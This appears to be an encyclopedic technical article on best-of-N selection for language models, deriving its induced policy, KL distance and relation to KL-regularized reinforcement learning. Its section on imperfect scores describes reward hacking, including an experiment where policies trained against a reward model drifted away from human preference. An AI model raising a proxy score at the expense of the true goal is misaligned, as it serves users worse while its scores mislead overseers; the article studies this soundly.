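# Best-of-N selection: the policy it induces, and whether it is a form of training

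## Sampling many answers and keeping one

Best-of-N selection, also called best-of-N sampling or BoN, is a method for getting a better answer from a language model without changing the model. The system samples N answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and returns the answer with the highest score. This takes extra computation at inference time, when the trained model answers a user. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, distinguish two ways of using such computation. In serial scaling the model writes one much longer output, and in parallel scaling it writes several outputs and the system returns one. Best-of-N is the simplest form of parallel scaling.

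Best-of-N selection takes only a few lines of code, but it changes how often users receive each possible answer. High-scoring answers become more likely than they are under the model's own probabilities. Reinforcement learning, the usual way of training a model on a score, also shifts answers toward high scores, and it fails in well-known ways when the score is faulty. How far selection shares those failures depends on what the two methods have in common, and partly on what "training" means.

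### Policies, samples and scores

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy, usually written π(y|x) for a prompt x and an answer y. The model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Sampling means picking tokens at random with these probabilities until an end marker is picked.

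Samples from the same prompt usually differ, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so all N samples would be identical. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used temperature 0.7 for its best-of-N samples. The unmodified model that supplies the samples is called the reference policy, π_ref, and the N answers are called candidates.

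The scores can come from a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Stiennon and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, built one to judge summaries of Reddit posts. They showed people two summaries of the same post and asked which was better. They then trained the network on these comparisons, of which they published more than 64,000, to minimize

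−log σ( r(x, y_better) − r(x, y_worse) ),

where r is the network's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss is small when the summary that people preferred gets a clearly higher score. After training, the difference between two scores estimates the log odds that a person will prefer one answer to the other. A lead of one point corresponds to a preference of about 73%, as Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, point out for their own reward model. The judgments behind such a network are noisy. In the Reddit project the hired labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

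For some tasks an automatic verifier can replace the reward model. A verifier is a program that checks an answer: it runs the tests on a piece of code, compares a number with the known solution, or steps through a formal proof. The score is then usually 1 or 0. With a reliable verifier, a few extra samples can add a good deal. SRE-Bench is a benchmark in which models reconstruct the logic of compiled software without its source code. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. (If every task had the same 88% chance of success on each independent attempt, four attempts would solve 99.98% of them, so the failures must cluster on certain hard tasks.)

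*A Survey on Parallel Reasoning* (2025) links gaps of this kind to a "prefix trap", in which a model that starts with a poor line of reasoning has trouble recovering, while a fresh sample may start differently. But a figure such as 99.2% counts a task as solved if any of the four attempts succeeds. A user benefits only if something can identify a successful attempt, and Sriraman and Block note that most real uses of language models allow no such check.

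### The procedure

Best-of-N runs as follows.

1. Fix a prompt x, a reference policy π_ref, a scoring function r and a number N.
2. Draw N candidates y₁, …, y_N independently from π_ref(·|x).
3. Compute the score r(x, y_i) of each candidate.
4. Return the candidate with the highest score, breaking ties at random, and discard the rest.

Suppose a tenant asks for a letter to the landlord about a broken boiler, and the system uses N = 4. It writes four letters, and the reward model scores them 0.3, 1.4, −0.2 and 0.9. The tenant receives the second letter, which has the highest score, and may never learn that there were others. If a neighbor makes the same request, the system draws four new letters from the same reference policy and may well return a different one.

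Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling all four would leave the tenant with the same letter. With N = 1, the procedure is the same as the reference policy, and each increase of one in N requires generating and scoring one more answer.

### Distance from the reference policy, and imperfect scores

Reinforcement learning uses the same two ingredients, samples and scores, in another way. The training program draws answers from the model, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) so that high-scoring answers become more probable. It repeats this many times. Developers rarely let the process chase the score without restraint. They add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write the resulting goal as

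maximize E_{y∼π}[ r(x, y) ] − β · D_KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

This is KL-regularized reinforcement learning. D_KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one policy has moved from another:

D_KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = E_{y∼π}[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

The divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer is than under the reference policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree. If the reference policy writes a particular letter one time in eight and the new policy writes it every time, the divergence is log 8, or about 2.1 nats.

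The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from its starting point. When Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against one of their reward models, the policy ended 3.8 nats from its starting point with a β of 0.10 and 19.0 nats away with a β of 0.05. They use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained.

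The second reason matters because the score is only a stand-in. The tenant wants a letter that gets the boiler repaired without starting a feud, and how well a letter does this is its true reward. The reward model's score is a proxy reward, and the two can differ in ordinary ways. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits. When the edits made a summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A reward model with this bias toward length would tend to give the tenant's longest letter the highest score. Sriraman and Block go further and doubt that a numerical true reward always exists. If people only ever say which of two answers they prefer, it is not clear that a number could measure anything beyond that ranking.

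Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward or fail to raise it. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people optimize for it. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately produced reward hacking by training a series of policies against an early version of their reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties. They then asked labelers to compare the output with human-written summaries. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more, the labelers' approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

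Goal drift is a different problem. It is a lasting change in what a system tends to pursue, and it shows on inputs that nobody scored. Suppose a developer trains a model on tenants' letters with the reward model that favors longer answers, and the model then also pads recipes and computer code, which the reward model never scored. The technical literature also uses "drift" in a weaker sense. Beirami and colleagues, for instance, use it for KL distance from the reference policy, and a KL distance on one set of prompts gives no information about behavior on others.

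### The name "rejection sampling"

Many papers call best-of-N "rejection sampling", a term that already had a precise meaning in statistics. Rejection sampling is a way to sample from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. One draws from an easier distribution and accepts each draw with a certain probability, which for language models would rise with the answer's score. Each draw is accepted or rejected independently of the others, the number of draws needed varies, and with the right acceptance probabilities the accepted answers follow the target distribution exactly. Best-of-N fixes the number of draws in advance and compares the candidates with each other, so a mediocre answer can be selected if the others are worse.

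When used loosely, "rejection sampling" can mean two things. Nakano and colleagues write "rejection sampling (best-of-n)" and mean selection alone. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses "rejection sampling" for generating candidates, keeping the top scorers and then fine-tuning the model on them, and reserves "best-of-N" for the version without fine-tuning. Readers therefore have to check whether a paper that uses the term changed any weights. It is safer to keep "rejection sampling" for the statistical method.

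### From research baseline to product

Best-of-N came into use with language models as a supplement to reinforcement learning that took less compute. Stiennon and colleagues needed summaries of varying quality for their labelers to compare, so besides training policies they took the best of N samples, with N between 8 and 512. They describe the result as "a mildly optimized policy requiring no training". They calculated from N alone that even the best of 512 was only 5.2 nats from the reference policy, while reinforcement learning reached 19. Fine-tuning their larger model with reinforcement learning also took about 320 GPU-days, which best-of-N avoided. Labelers then judged some of the selected summaries, and those judgments became training data for later reward models.

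A year later, best-of-N was one of the main methods in the WebGPT project. Nakano and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained versions of GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions from a Reddit forum with references. They first trained the models to imitate human demonstrations, then compared two ways of using a reward model, best-of-N and reinforcement learning. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time. They preferred answers from a model trained further with reinforcement learning to that same baseline 58% of the time. Combining the two methods did little better than selection alone.

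The comparison favored the best-of-64 system, which used 64 times as much computation to write each answer. Each attempt could also visit different websites, so the reward model could judge the findings with hindsight. According to the paper, the reward model had learned mostly from imitation and best-of-N outputs, which may have made it harder for selection to exploit than for reinforcement learning. The result therefore showed that best-of-N is competitive with reinforcement learning, at least when enough computation is available at inference, but not that it makes better use of a reward model.

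Developers soon began using selected answers as training data. Meta trained Llama 2 (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) partly on best-of-N outputs, as Beirami and colleagues recount. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that, for Llama 3, the team typically sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt from the latest chat model and used a reward model to choose which one to add to the fine-tuning data.

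By 2025 selection among parallel samples had also become a visible product feature. In June of that year OpenAI added it to Codex, its programming agent (Gülen, *ChatGPT Codex now offers multiple code options per task*, 2025). Codex writes several solutions to one task, and the user picks one. The company's announcement, reproduced in the post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously* on its forum, calls the feature "Best-of-N". Cursor (2026), the maker of a code editor, introduced a command named /best-of-n that gives one task to several models at once. A supervising agent comments on the results, and the user chooses one or asks the agent to merge parts of several.

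Neither product matches the textbook procedure exactly. In both, a person's judgment replaces the scoring function, and Cursor's candidates come from different models, so there is no single reference policy. Google's Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini models, differs even more. According to Google's description, quoted in *Deep Think in the Gemini app* (Willison, 2025), the model generates many ideas in parallel and sometimes revises or combines them, so the final answer may not be one of the original samples. Lambert believes that methods related to best-of-N are common in the expensive "Pro" tiers of chat services.

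### Three senses of "training"

Nakano and colleagues list best-of-N as one of their "four main training methods", but note in the same list that it needs no additional training. Lambert classes it as a sampling technique because it leaves the underlying model unmodified, but still considers it fair in some contexts to compare it with trained models, since one can measure the KL distance of both. Beirami and colleagues describe it as an alignment method that amounts to sampling from a new policy. These authors agree on the facts but attach different conditions to the word "training", at least three of which should be distinguished.

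The weakest condition for counting a procedure as training is that it raises the score of the outputs. One can test this by running the same prompts with and without the procedure and comparing the average scores. Many procedures meet this condition. If the score measured politeness, for example, adding "please be polite" to every prompt would probably count as training.

Most people who object to that example think training must make a lasting change to the system. The test is to stop the procedure, switch off the scorer, draw a single answer, and see whether it comes from a different distribution than before. Fine-tuning passes because the new weights remain, but the request for politeness fails because its effect ends when someone deletes it from the prompt.

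A lasting change can still be narrow. Suppose a company stores the winning letter for every prompt it has scored and returns that letter whenever the prompt recurs. The system has changed permanently, but it responds to new prompts exactly as before. A third condition is therefore that the change carries over to inputs nobody scored. Stiennon and colleagues observed a benign example of this. Their models, trained with human feedback only on Reddit posts, summarized news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries.

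The conditions matter because reward hacking and goal drift depend on different ones. Reward hacking can begin as soon as outputs shift toward higher scores on an imperfect measure, whether or not any change in the system lasts. Goal drift, by definition, requires a lasting change that carries over. Whether a change has lasted may depend on whether the system includes only the weights or also the sampler, the scorer and any store of past answers.

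## The distribution of the selected answer

The answer best-of-N returns is random because the N candidates are random. For any prompt, each possible answer has a probability of being returned, so the reference policy and the selection step together form a new policy, π_N. Its probabilities depend only on the reference policy, the scorer's ranking of the answers, and N.

### From scores to score quantiles

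The derivation replaces each answer's score with its score quantile, the share of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt that score no higher:

F(y) = P_{z∼π_ref}[ r(x, z) ≤ r(x, y) ].

If a letter to the landlord scores higher than 95% of the letters the model would write, its quantile is 0.95, whatever its raw score. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) interpret the quantile as a win rate in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, since it is the probability that a new answer from the model would score lower.

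Suppose for now that scores vary continuously, so that two candidates never tie. Four steps then give the distribution of the winner.

1. Draw one answer from the reference policy and note its quantile u. This number is uniform between 0 and 1: a tenth of all answers lie in the bottom tenth, a tenth in the next, and so on.
2. Draw N candidates, which gives N independent uniform numbers. A higher score means a higher quantile, so the winner is the candidate with the largest u.
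3. The largest of the N numbers is at most u only if every one of them is. Each is at most u with probability u, so the probability for all N is u^N.
4. Differentiate u^N to get the density of the winner's quantile, N u^(N−1).

*Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) follows the same approach and uses the density to compute the selected answer's average score, ∫ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du, where Q(u) is the score at quantile u.

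Under the reference policy the density is 1 at every quantile. Selection therefore multiplies an answer's probability by N u^(N−1):

π_N(y|x) = N F(y)^(N−1) · π_ref(y|x).

With N = 4, answers near the top become almost four times as likely as before. The median answer becomes half as likely (4 × 0.5³), and an answer at the tenth percentile becomes 1/250 as likely. The multiplier never exceeds N, so selection can make a rare answer at most N times as likely. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) point out in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that the optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning (the tilted distribution) also reweights the reference policy, but with a different multiplier.

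When N is large, only answers close to the top become more likely. At N = 64, these are the answers above a quantile of about 0.936. An answer that beats 90% of what the model writes becomes about one-twelfth as likely as before, and the median answer is almost never selected. The selected answer comes from the top 1% with probability 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47%. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Whether or Where?* that a scorer's fault in the top percentile alone can decide what a deployed system returns while barely changing the averages developers usually use to judge reward models.

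### Only the ranks matter

The scores enter π_N only through F, which depends only on how the answers rank by score. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores therefore leaves the policy unchanged. Examples include doubling the scores, adding 100 to them, cubing them or squashing them into the range from 0 to 1.

The rescaling can differ from prompt to prompt. This is useful because, as Jacobson and colleagues note, a reward model trained on comparisons learns only relative preferences within a prompt. A letter and a recipe that both score 1.4 may differ in quality, but best-of-N never compares answers to different prompts.

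Selection also ignores how far the highest score is above the others. The tenant's letter that scored 1.4 beat one that scored 0.9, and it would also have beaten one that scored 1.39. If the score difference estimates the log odds of a person's preference, a difference of 0.01 means that people would prefer the winner about 50.2% of the time. The policy moves just as far from the reference policy on a prompt where all the candidates are about equally good as on one where they differ greatly.

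A rescaling that makes different scores equal changes the policy. Rounding every score to a whole number, or replacing it with pass or fail, creates ties, and best-of-N then picks randomly among the tied candidates instead of using their original ranking.

### Win rate against the reference policy

The same argument about ranks gives the win rate, which is how often the selected answer outscores a single fresh answer from the reference policy. If we draw N + 1 answers from the reference policy and pick one at random as the fresh answer, the other N are the candidates. Each of the N + 1 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the fresh answer wins with probability 1/(N + 1) and best-of-N wins with probability N/(N + 1). The second sample raises the win rate from 50% to 67%, while the sixty-fifth adds about 0.02 percentage points.

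This result has two conditions, one of which is that the scorer that selects the answer also judges the comparison. By the formula, the reward model in the WebGPT experiments would score the best of 64 answers above a single answer 98.5% of the time, but people preferred the best of 64 only 68% of the time. Some of that difference comes from noise in people's judgments and some from errors in the reward model, and the formula cannot separate the two.

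The other condition is that there are no ties. Beirami and colleagues count a tie as half a win and prove that the win rate of best-of-N is then at most N/(N + 1). If all scores differ and no single answer has a probability above δ, the win rate is at most (N − 1)δ/2 below this bound.

### A finite set of answers

A language model's answers are separate texts, each with its own positive probability, so quantiles move in jumps. Each answer then occupies an interval of quantiles as wide as its probability. Let F⁻(y) be the probability that an answer from the reference policy scores strictly lower than y. The interval for y runs from F⁻(y) to F(y), and best-of-N returns y when the largest of N uniform draws lands in it. Assuming that all scores differ, Beirami and colleagues obtain

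π_N(y|x) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

In the formula, F(y)^N is the probability that no candidate scores higher than y, and F⁻(y)^N is the probability that all of them score lower. The difference is the probability that the highest score equals y's.

As an example, take a model with only three possible answers to a prompt, and let N = 10.

| Answer | Reference probability | F⁻ | F | Probability under best-of-10 | Multiplier |
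|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.028 | 0.04 |
| Middle score | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.876 | 3.0 |
| Highest score | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.096 | 9.6 |

With N = 10, best-of-N rarely selects the answer that the model gives 70% of the time. It usually selects the middle answer instead, because the best answer appears among ten candidates less than a tenth of the time. With N = 100, the best answer's probability reaches 63%, and the middle answer's falls back to 37%. Increasing N can therefore raise an answer's probability and then lower it. The win rate at N = 10 is 84.5%, below the ceiling of 10/11 (90.9%), because best-of-N and the reference policy often tie by both returning the middle answer.

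When several answers share a score, F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N is the probability that best-of-N selects one of them. Random tie-breaking divides this probability among them in proportion to their reference probabilities. A pass/fail verifier, for example, creates two groups. If a share p of the model's programs pass, best-of-N returns a passing program with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, and the ratio of any two passing programs' probabilities is the same as under the reference model.

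### Distance from the reference policy

The KL divergence of π_N from the reference policy is the average logarithm of the multiplier, taken over selected answers. With continuous scores this average depends on N alone:

D_KL( π_N ‖ π_ref ) = ∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) log( N u^(N−1) ) du = log N + (N − 1) ∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) log u du.

Integration by parts turns the last integral into −∫₀¹ u^(N−1) du, which equals −1/N. The result is

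D_KL( π_N ‖ π_ref ) = log N − (N − 1)/N.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains this formula intuitively by describing best-of-N as roughly taking the top 1/N of the distribution. Sampling only from that slice would make each answer in it N times as likely, which gives a distance of log N. Best-of-N is less strict, because for large N there is about a 37% chance that no candidate comes from the top 1/N, and the winner then lies below it. The second term, which approaches one nat, accounts for this difference.

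| N | KL formula (nats) | Win rate without ties | Chance that the winner is in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 15% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 47% |
| 1000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Neither the model nor the scorer appears in the formula, so researchers could plot best-of-N results against KL distance without having to measure the distance. The distance also grows slowly with N. In OpenAI's summarization experiments, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL distance of about 10 nats before the true reward began to fall. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach the same distance.

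### Why the formula is only an upper bound

The derivation assumed continuous scores, so OpenAI's post gives the formula for distributions without point masses (single outcomes with positive probability). A language model's distribution consists entirely of point masses, but many papers used the formula as an exact value. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) lists several, including the work by Stiennon and colleagues, whose figure of 5.2 nats for the best of 512 summaries comes from the formula. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula gives an upper bound, so the best-of-512 policy was at most 5.2 nats from the reference policy.

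In the three-answer example, the logarithms of the unrounded multipliers are −3.21, 1.11 and 2.26. The distance is their average weighted by the new probabilities, which is 1.09 nats, while the formula gives 1.40.

A still simpler case from Beirami and colleagues shows that the error has no limit. A model gives two answers with probability one half each, and the scorer prefers the second. Best-of-N returns the first only if all N candidates are the first, which has probability 1/2^N. The distance is

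D_KL = log 2 − h(1/2^N),

where h(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. This never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. Once the system almost always returns the better answer, extra samples have nothing left to change, but the formula keeps growing and reaches 5.91 at N = 1000. In general, if a single answer has the highest score and the reference policy gives it probability ε, the true distance levels off at log(1/ε). For the three-answer model that is log 100, or 4.6 nats.

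The proof uses the intervals again. In the continuous case, the multiplier N u^(N−1) rises across each answer's interval. A real answer is a single text, so it gets one multiplier, the average over its interval. The KL divergence is the integral of t log t over the intervals, where t is the multiplier. Because t log t is convex, its average over an interval is at least its value at the average multiplier. Replacing the varying multiplier with its average therefore never increases an interval's contribution, and summing over all answers gives the bound.

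Mroueh reaches the same bound from the data processing inequality, a theorem that applying the same operation to two distributions cannot move them further apart. Here the operation turns a quantile into an answer. Mroueh's conditions for equality are that no two answers share a score and that the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function, though no language model meets the second condition exactly.

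How much this matters depends on the prompt and the scorer. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overshoots by at most 2N(N − 1)δ if all scores differ and no answer has a probability above δ. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch argue that the formula is almost exact for language models, because there are so many possible responses and each one is improbable. This is convincing for long answers with distinct scores. If a model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 80%, that exact answer has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, and the error at N = 64 is negligible.

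The formula can be loose when answers are short. Beirami and colleagues computed distances for individual prompts with Google's Gemma 9B. On a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", where the model concentrates on very few answers, the formula was already loose at about 20 samples. They picked these prompts by hand. They scored answers by the model's own log probability, which tends to widen the gap between the formula and the true distance because the most probable answer always ranks highest. The trends were similar when they scored answers by brevity instead.

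The formula also fails when texts tie in score, even if each text is improbable. If a fifth of a model's programs pass their tests, the best of 16 is 1.44 nats from the reference policy, against 1.84 by the formula. No number of samples can take the distance past log 5, or 1.61 nats, because selection does not favor one passing program over another. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) gives the corresponding limit, log(m/k), for a fixed pool of m equally likely answers of which k tie for the top score. A scorer that gives many answers the top score therefore keeps best-of-N close to the reference policy.

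The formula errs only by overstating how far best-of-N is from the reference policy. Where studies plotted win rate against the formula, best-of-N's true trade-off between win rate and distance is therefore at least as good as the published one.

To estimate the distance more tightly, Beirami and colleagues use the reference probability ε of each answer the system returns. Best-of-N can return an answer only if it is among the candidates, and the probability of that is 1 − (1 − ε)^N. The answer's multiplier is therefore at most (1 − (1 − ε)^N)/ε, and the average logarithm of this quantity is another upper bound on the distance. For the three-answer model, the bound is 1.28 nats. When every answer is very rare, the bound is too high by almost one nat, so they combine it with the older formula into an estimator that was close to the exact distance in their tests. They conjecture that the estimator's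 average is never below the true distance, and this held in tens of thousands of random numerical trials.

### Easy to sample, hard to compute

Drawing an answer from π_N takes N samples and N scores. Computing the probability of a particular answer y is much harder, because the exact formula needs F(y), the total probability of every text that scores no higher than y, and there are too many such texts to list and score. A language model gives the probability of an answer one token at a time, but π_N has no such shortcut because selection acts on finished answers. When the answer is a letter, for example, the probability that best-of-N gives to its first word depends on how all the letters that might follow from that word would score.

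Even the reference probability may be unavailable. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a company that adapts another firm's model through an interface that returns text without probabilities. When probabilities are available, those of whole answers can be so small that calculations with them become unstable.

The multiplier is easier to find than the probability. It equals

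π_N(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) = ( F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N ) / ( F(y) − F⁻(y) ),

and both F and F⁻ are probabilities of simple comparisons. Schweisthal and colleagues estimate them by drawing a pool of answers and counting how many score below y and how many score no higher. The same pool works for every N up to its size, because one can consider all the groups of N answers that it contains. A pool of 100 letters, for example, contains 3,921,225 groups of four. If no scores tie, the letter with the eleventh-highest score wins in 113,564 of them, or 2.9%. This share is that letter's weight in an estimate of how best-of-4 behaves, and the estimate requires no new samples.

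Such estimates become noisy when N is large, because selection then concentrates on answers that appear rarely or not at all in the pool. At N = 64, an answer at quantile 0.99 has a multiplier of about 34, and one at 0.999 has a multiplier of about 60, but these quantiles are hard to distinguish with a pool of 100 answers.

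## Comparison with the optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning

KL-regularized reinforcement learning balances a higher average score against distance from the reference policy. A short calculation gives a formula for the optimal policy, which we can compare directly with π_N even if gradient training doesn't reach that optimum.

### The tilted distribution

Fix a prompt x and a penalty coefficient β above zero. The tilted distribution is

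π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x), with Z(x) = E_{y∼π_ref}[ exp( r(x, y)/β ) ].

The number Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Three steps show that π_β is the optimum.

1. Take any policy π and put the reward inside the logarithm of the KL term. The goal E_π[r] − β D_KL( π ‖ π_ref ) becomes −β E_π[ log( π / (π_ref · exp(r/β)) ) ].
2. The denominator π_ref · exp(r/β) equals Z · π_β. Substituting this gives β log Z − β D_KL( π ‖ π_β ).
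3. The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π_β and negative otherwise.

The optimum is therefore unique, its value is β log Z, and any other policy falls short by β times its KL divergence from π_β. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that training on many prompts averages separate problems of this kind, so each prompt can be solved separately. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) traces the result about the optimum to earlier work on control as inference and notes that the same proof underlies variational inference, a standard way to approximate a probability distribution.

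In the formulas below, the temperature parameter β is the penalty coefficient. Some papers define β as the inverse of this coefficient, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) does in proving the same result, and others use λ for one or the other.

Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the KL-regularized optimum, because Z absorbs the constant, but doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Neither change affects the best-of-N policy.

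### Reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the tilted distribution π_β is the posterior. Suppose the score of a letter to the landlord is the logarithm of the probability that it gets the boiler repaired. With β = 1, exp(r/β) is three times as large for a letter with a 60% chance of success as for one with a 20% chance, and π_β is the distribution of the model's letters given that they succeed. With β = 1/2, the ratio is nine, which corresponds to conditioning on two independent successes.

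Without the KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward. They conclude that the KL term is essential, and doubt that reinforcement learning is a good framework for fine-tuning language models.

They also treat choosing a target distribution and producing answers from it as separate tasks. Training changes the weights to bring the policy close to the posterior, while sampling methods keep the old weights and approximate the posterior at inference time. On this view, selection and training can share the same target, and a faulty reward makes that target wrong for both.

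Korbak and colleagues concede that their account does not explain some findings, such as earlier experiments in which average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL distance during training. The tilted distribution behaves this way in one simple case, when the reference policy's scores follow a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is σ, tilting raises the mean score by σ²/β at a KL distance of σ²/(2β²) nats, so the gain is σ times the square root of twice the distance.

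### Exact draws by rejection sampling

Rejection sampling, in the strict statistical sense, can draw from the tilted distribution without any training. It accepts each draw y from π_ref with probability exp( (r(x, y) − r_max)/β ), where r_max is the highest score any answer can get.

The chance of drawing y and then accepting it is π_ref(y|x) times the acceptance probability. This product is proportional to π_β(y|x), so accepted answers follow the tilted distribution exactly.

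*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives the acceptance rate of rejection sampling as the acceptance probability averaged over the reference policy. The reciprocal of this rate is the average number of draws per accepted answer, and it equals M, the largest factor by which tilting multiplies any answer's probability. Block and Polyanskiy (2023) show in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* that about M log(1/δ) draws are enough to get at least one acceptance with probability 1 − δ.

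M can be large when top scores are rare. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the best possible letter lies four standard deviations above the average. With β equal to half a standard deviation, tilting raises the average score by almost two standard deviations, but each accepted letter takes about 410 draws. Best-of-19 is nearly the same distance from the reference policy, 2.0 nats, and raises the average by 1.84 standard deviations. Exact sampling therefore takes over twenty times as many draws for a slightly better average. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) identifies low acceptance rates as the method's main difficulty.

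Allowing a small error does not always greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Block and Polyanskiy consider every rule that picks one of n samples from a source distribution, and ask how large n must be for the output to come within total variation distance ε of a target. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If only the target's KL distance from the source is known, n may have to grow exponentially in that distance divided by ε. In the worst case, no selection rule does much better than a modified form of rejection sampling.

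In practice, r_max is also unknown for a real model and prompt. Liu and colleagues estimate the acceptance probabilities from 64 sampled answers, so their version is only approximate. They use the accepted answers as training data. They note that as β goes to zero, their procedure accepts only the highest-scoring answer, which makes best-of-N a special case. They criticize best-of-N for trusting the reward model without any regularization. That criticism is too strong for a fixed N, because N limits how far selection can move the policy.

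### The reward that best-of-N optimizes

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, make the role of N precise. Assume again that no two candidates tie. The multiplier of best-of-N can be rewritten as an exponential:

N F(y)^(N−1) = N · exp( (N − 1) log F(y) ).

The ratio of the best-of-N policy to the base policy, N·F(y)^(N−1), has the form exp(r/β)/Z, where the reward r is log F(y), β = 1/(N − 1) and Z = 1/N. Best-of-N is therefore the exact optimum of a KL-regularized problem whose reward is the logarithm of the score quantile F(y) instead of the raw score. Changing N changes only the problem's KL penalty coefficient β, which is 1/3 for best-of-4 and 1/63 for best-of-64.

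F(y) is the win rate of y against the reference policy, so this reward is the logarithm of a win rate. It rises by 3.9 from an answer at the first percentile (−4.6) to the median answer (−0.69), but only by 0.69 from the median to the best answer (0). As Sessa and colleagues point out, this reward favors avoiding bad answers over finding excellent ones. They conjecture that this property, together with the fact that the reward does not depend on the scale of the scores, makes the objective harder to hack than an ordinary reward.

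For a finite set of answers, where the same text can appear twice among the candidates, the reward needs a correction:

log F(y) + (1/(N − 1)) · log( 1 + q + q² + … + q^(N−1) ), with q = F⁻(y)/F(y).

The added term lies between 0 and (log N)/(N − 1), which is 0.46 for N = 4 and 0.07 for N = 64. If every answer is rare, q is close to 1 for nearly all of them, so the added term is nearly constant and has almost no effect.

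A developer might care about the win rate itself rather than its logarithm. In the BoNBoN paper, Gui and colleagues look for the policy with the highest win rate against the reference policy at a given KL distance. The win rate is the average of F, so the best policy is the tilted distribution with F as the reward. Best-of-N tilts by log F instead, but they find that its win rate is less than one percentage point below the optimum. The gap is largest at N = 2, where best-of-N wins 66.7% of the time and the optimal policy about 67.6%.

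### Matching the raw score

Reinforcement learning normally uses the raw score, so the comparison now depends on how the scores are distributed. In the simplest case, the scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each score then equals its own quantile, so Gui and colleagues' win-rate formulas also give the average raw score. In the following table, β is set so that both policies have the same average raw score.

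| N | Average score | KL distance of best-of-N | KL distance of the tilted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.193 | 0.173 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.636 | 0.617 |
| 8 | 0.889 | 1.204 | 1.197 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 1.835 | 1.833 |

Best-of-4 has about 3% more KL divergence than necessary for its average of 0.80, and the excess falls to 0.1% by N = 16. The tilted distribution with the same average (β = 0.208) still has a different shape. It makes the best answers 4.84 times as likely and the worst ones 0.04 times as likely, while best-of-4 multiplies their probabilities by 4 and 0. No rule that picks one of four candidates could reproduce the tilted distribution here, because selecting from four can make an answer at most four times as likely.

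Best-of-N matches the tilted distribution less closely for other score distributions. With normally distributed scores, best-of-19 raises the mean score by 1.84 standard deviations at a KL divergence of 2.00 nats, while the tilted distribution achieves the same gain at 1.70 nats.

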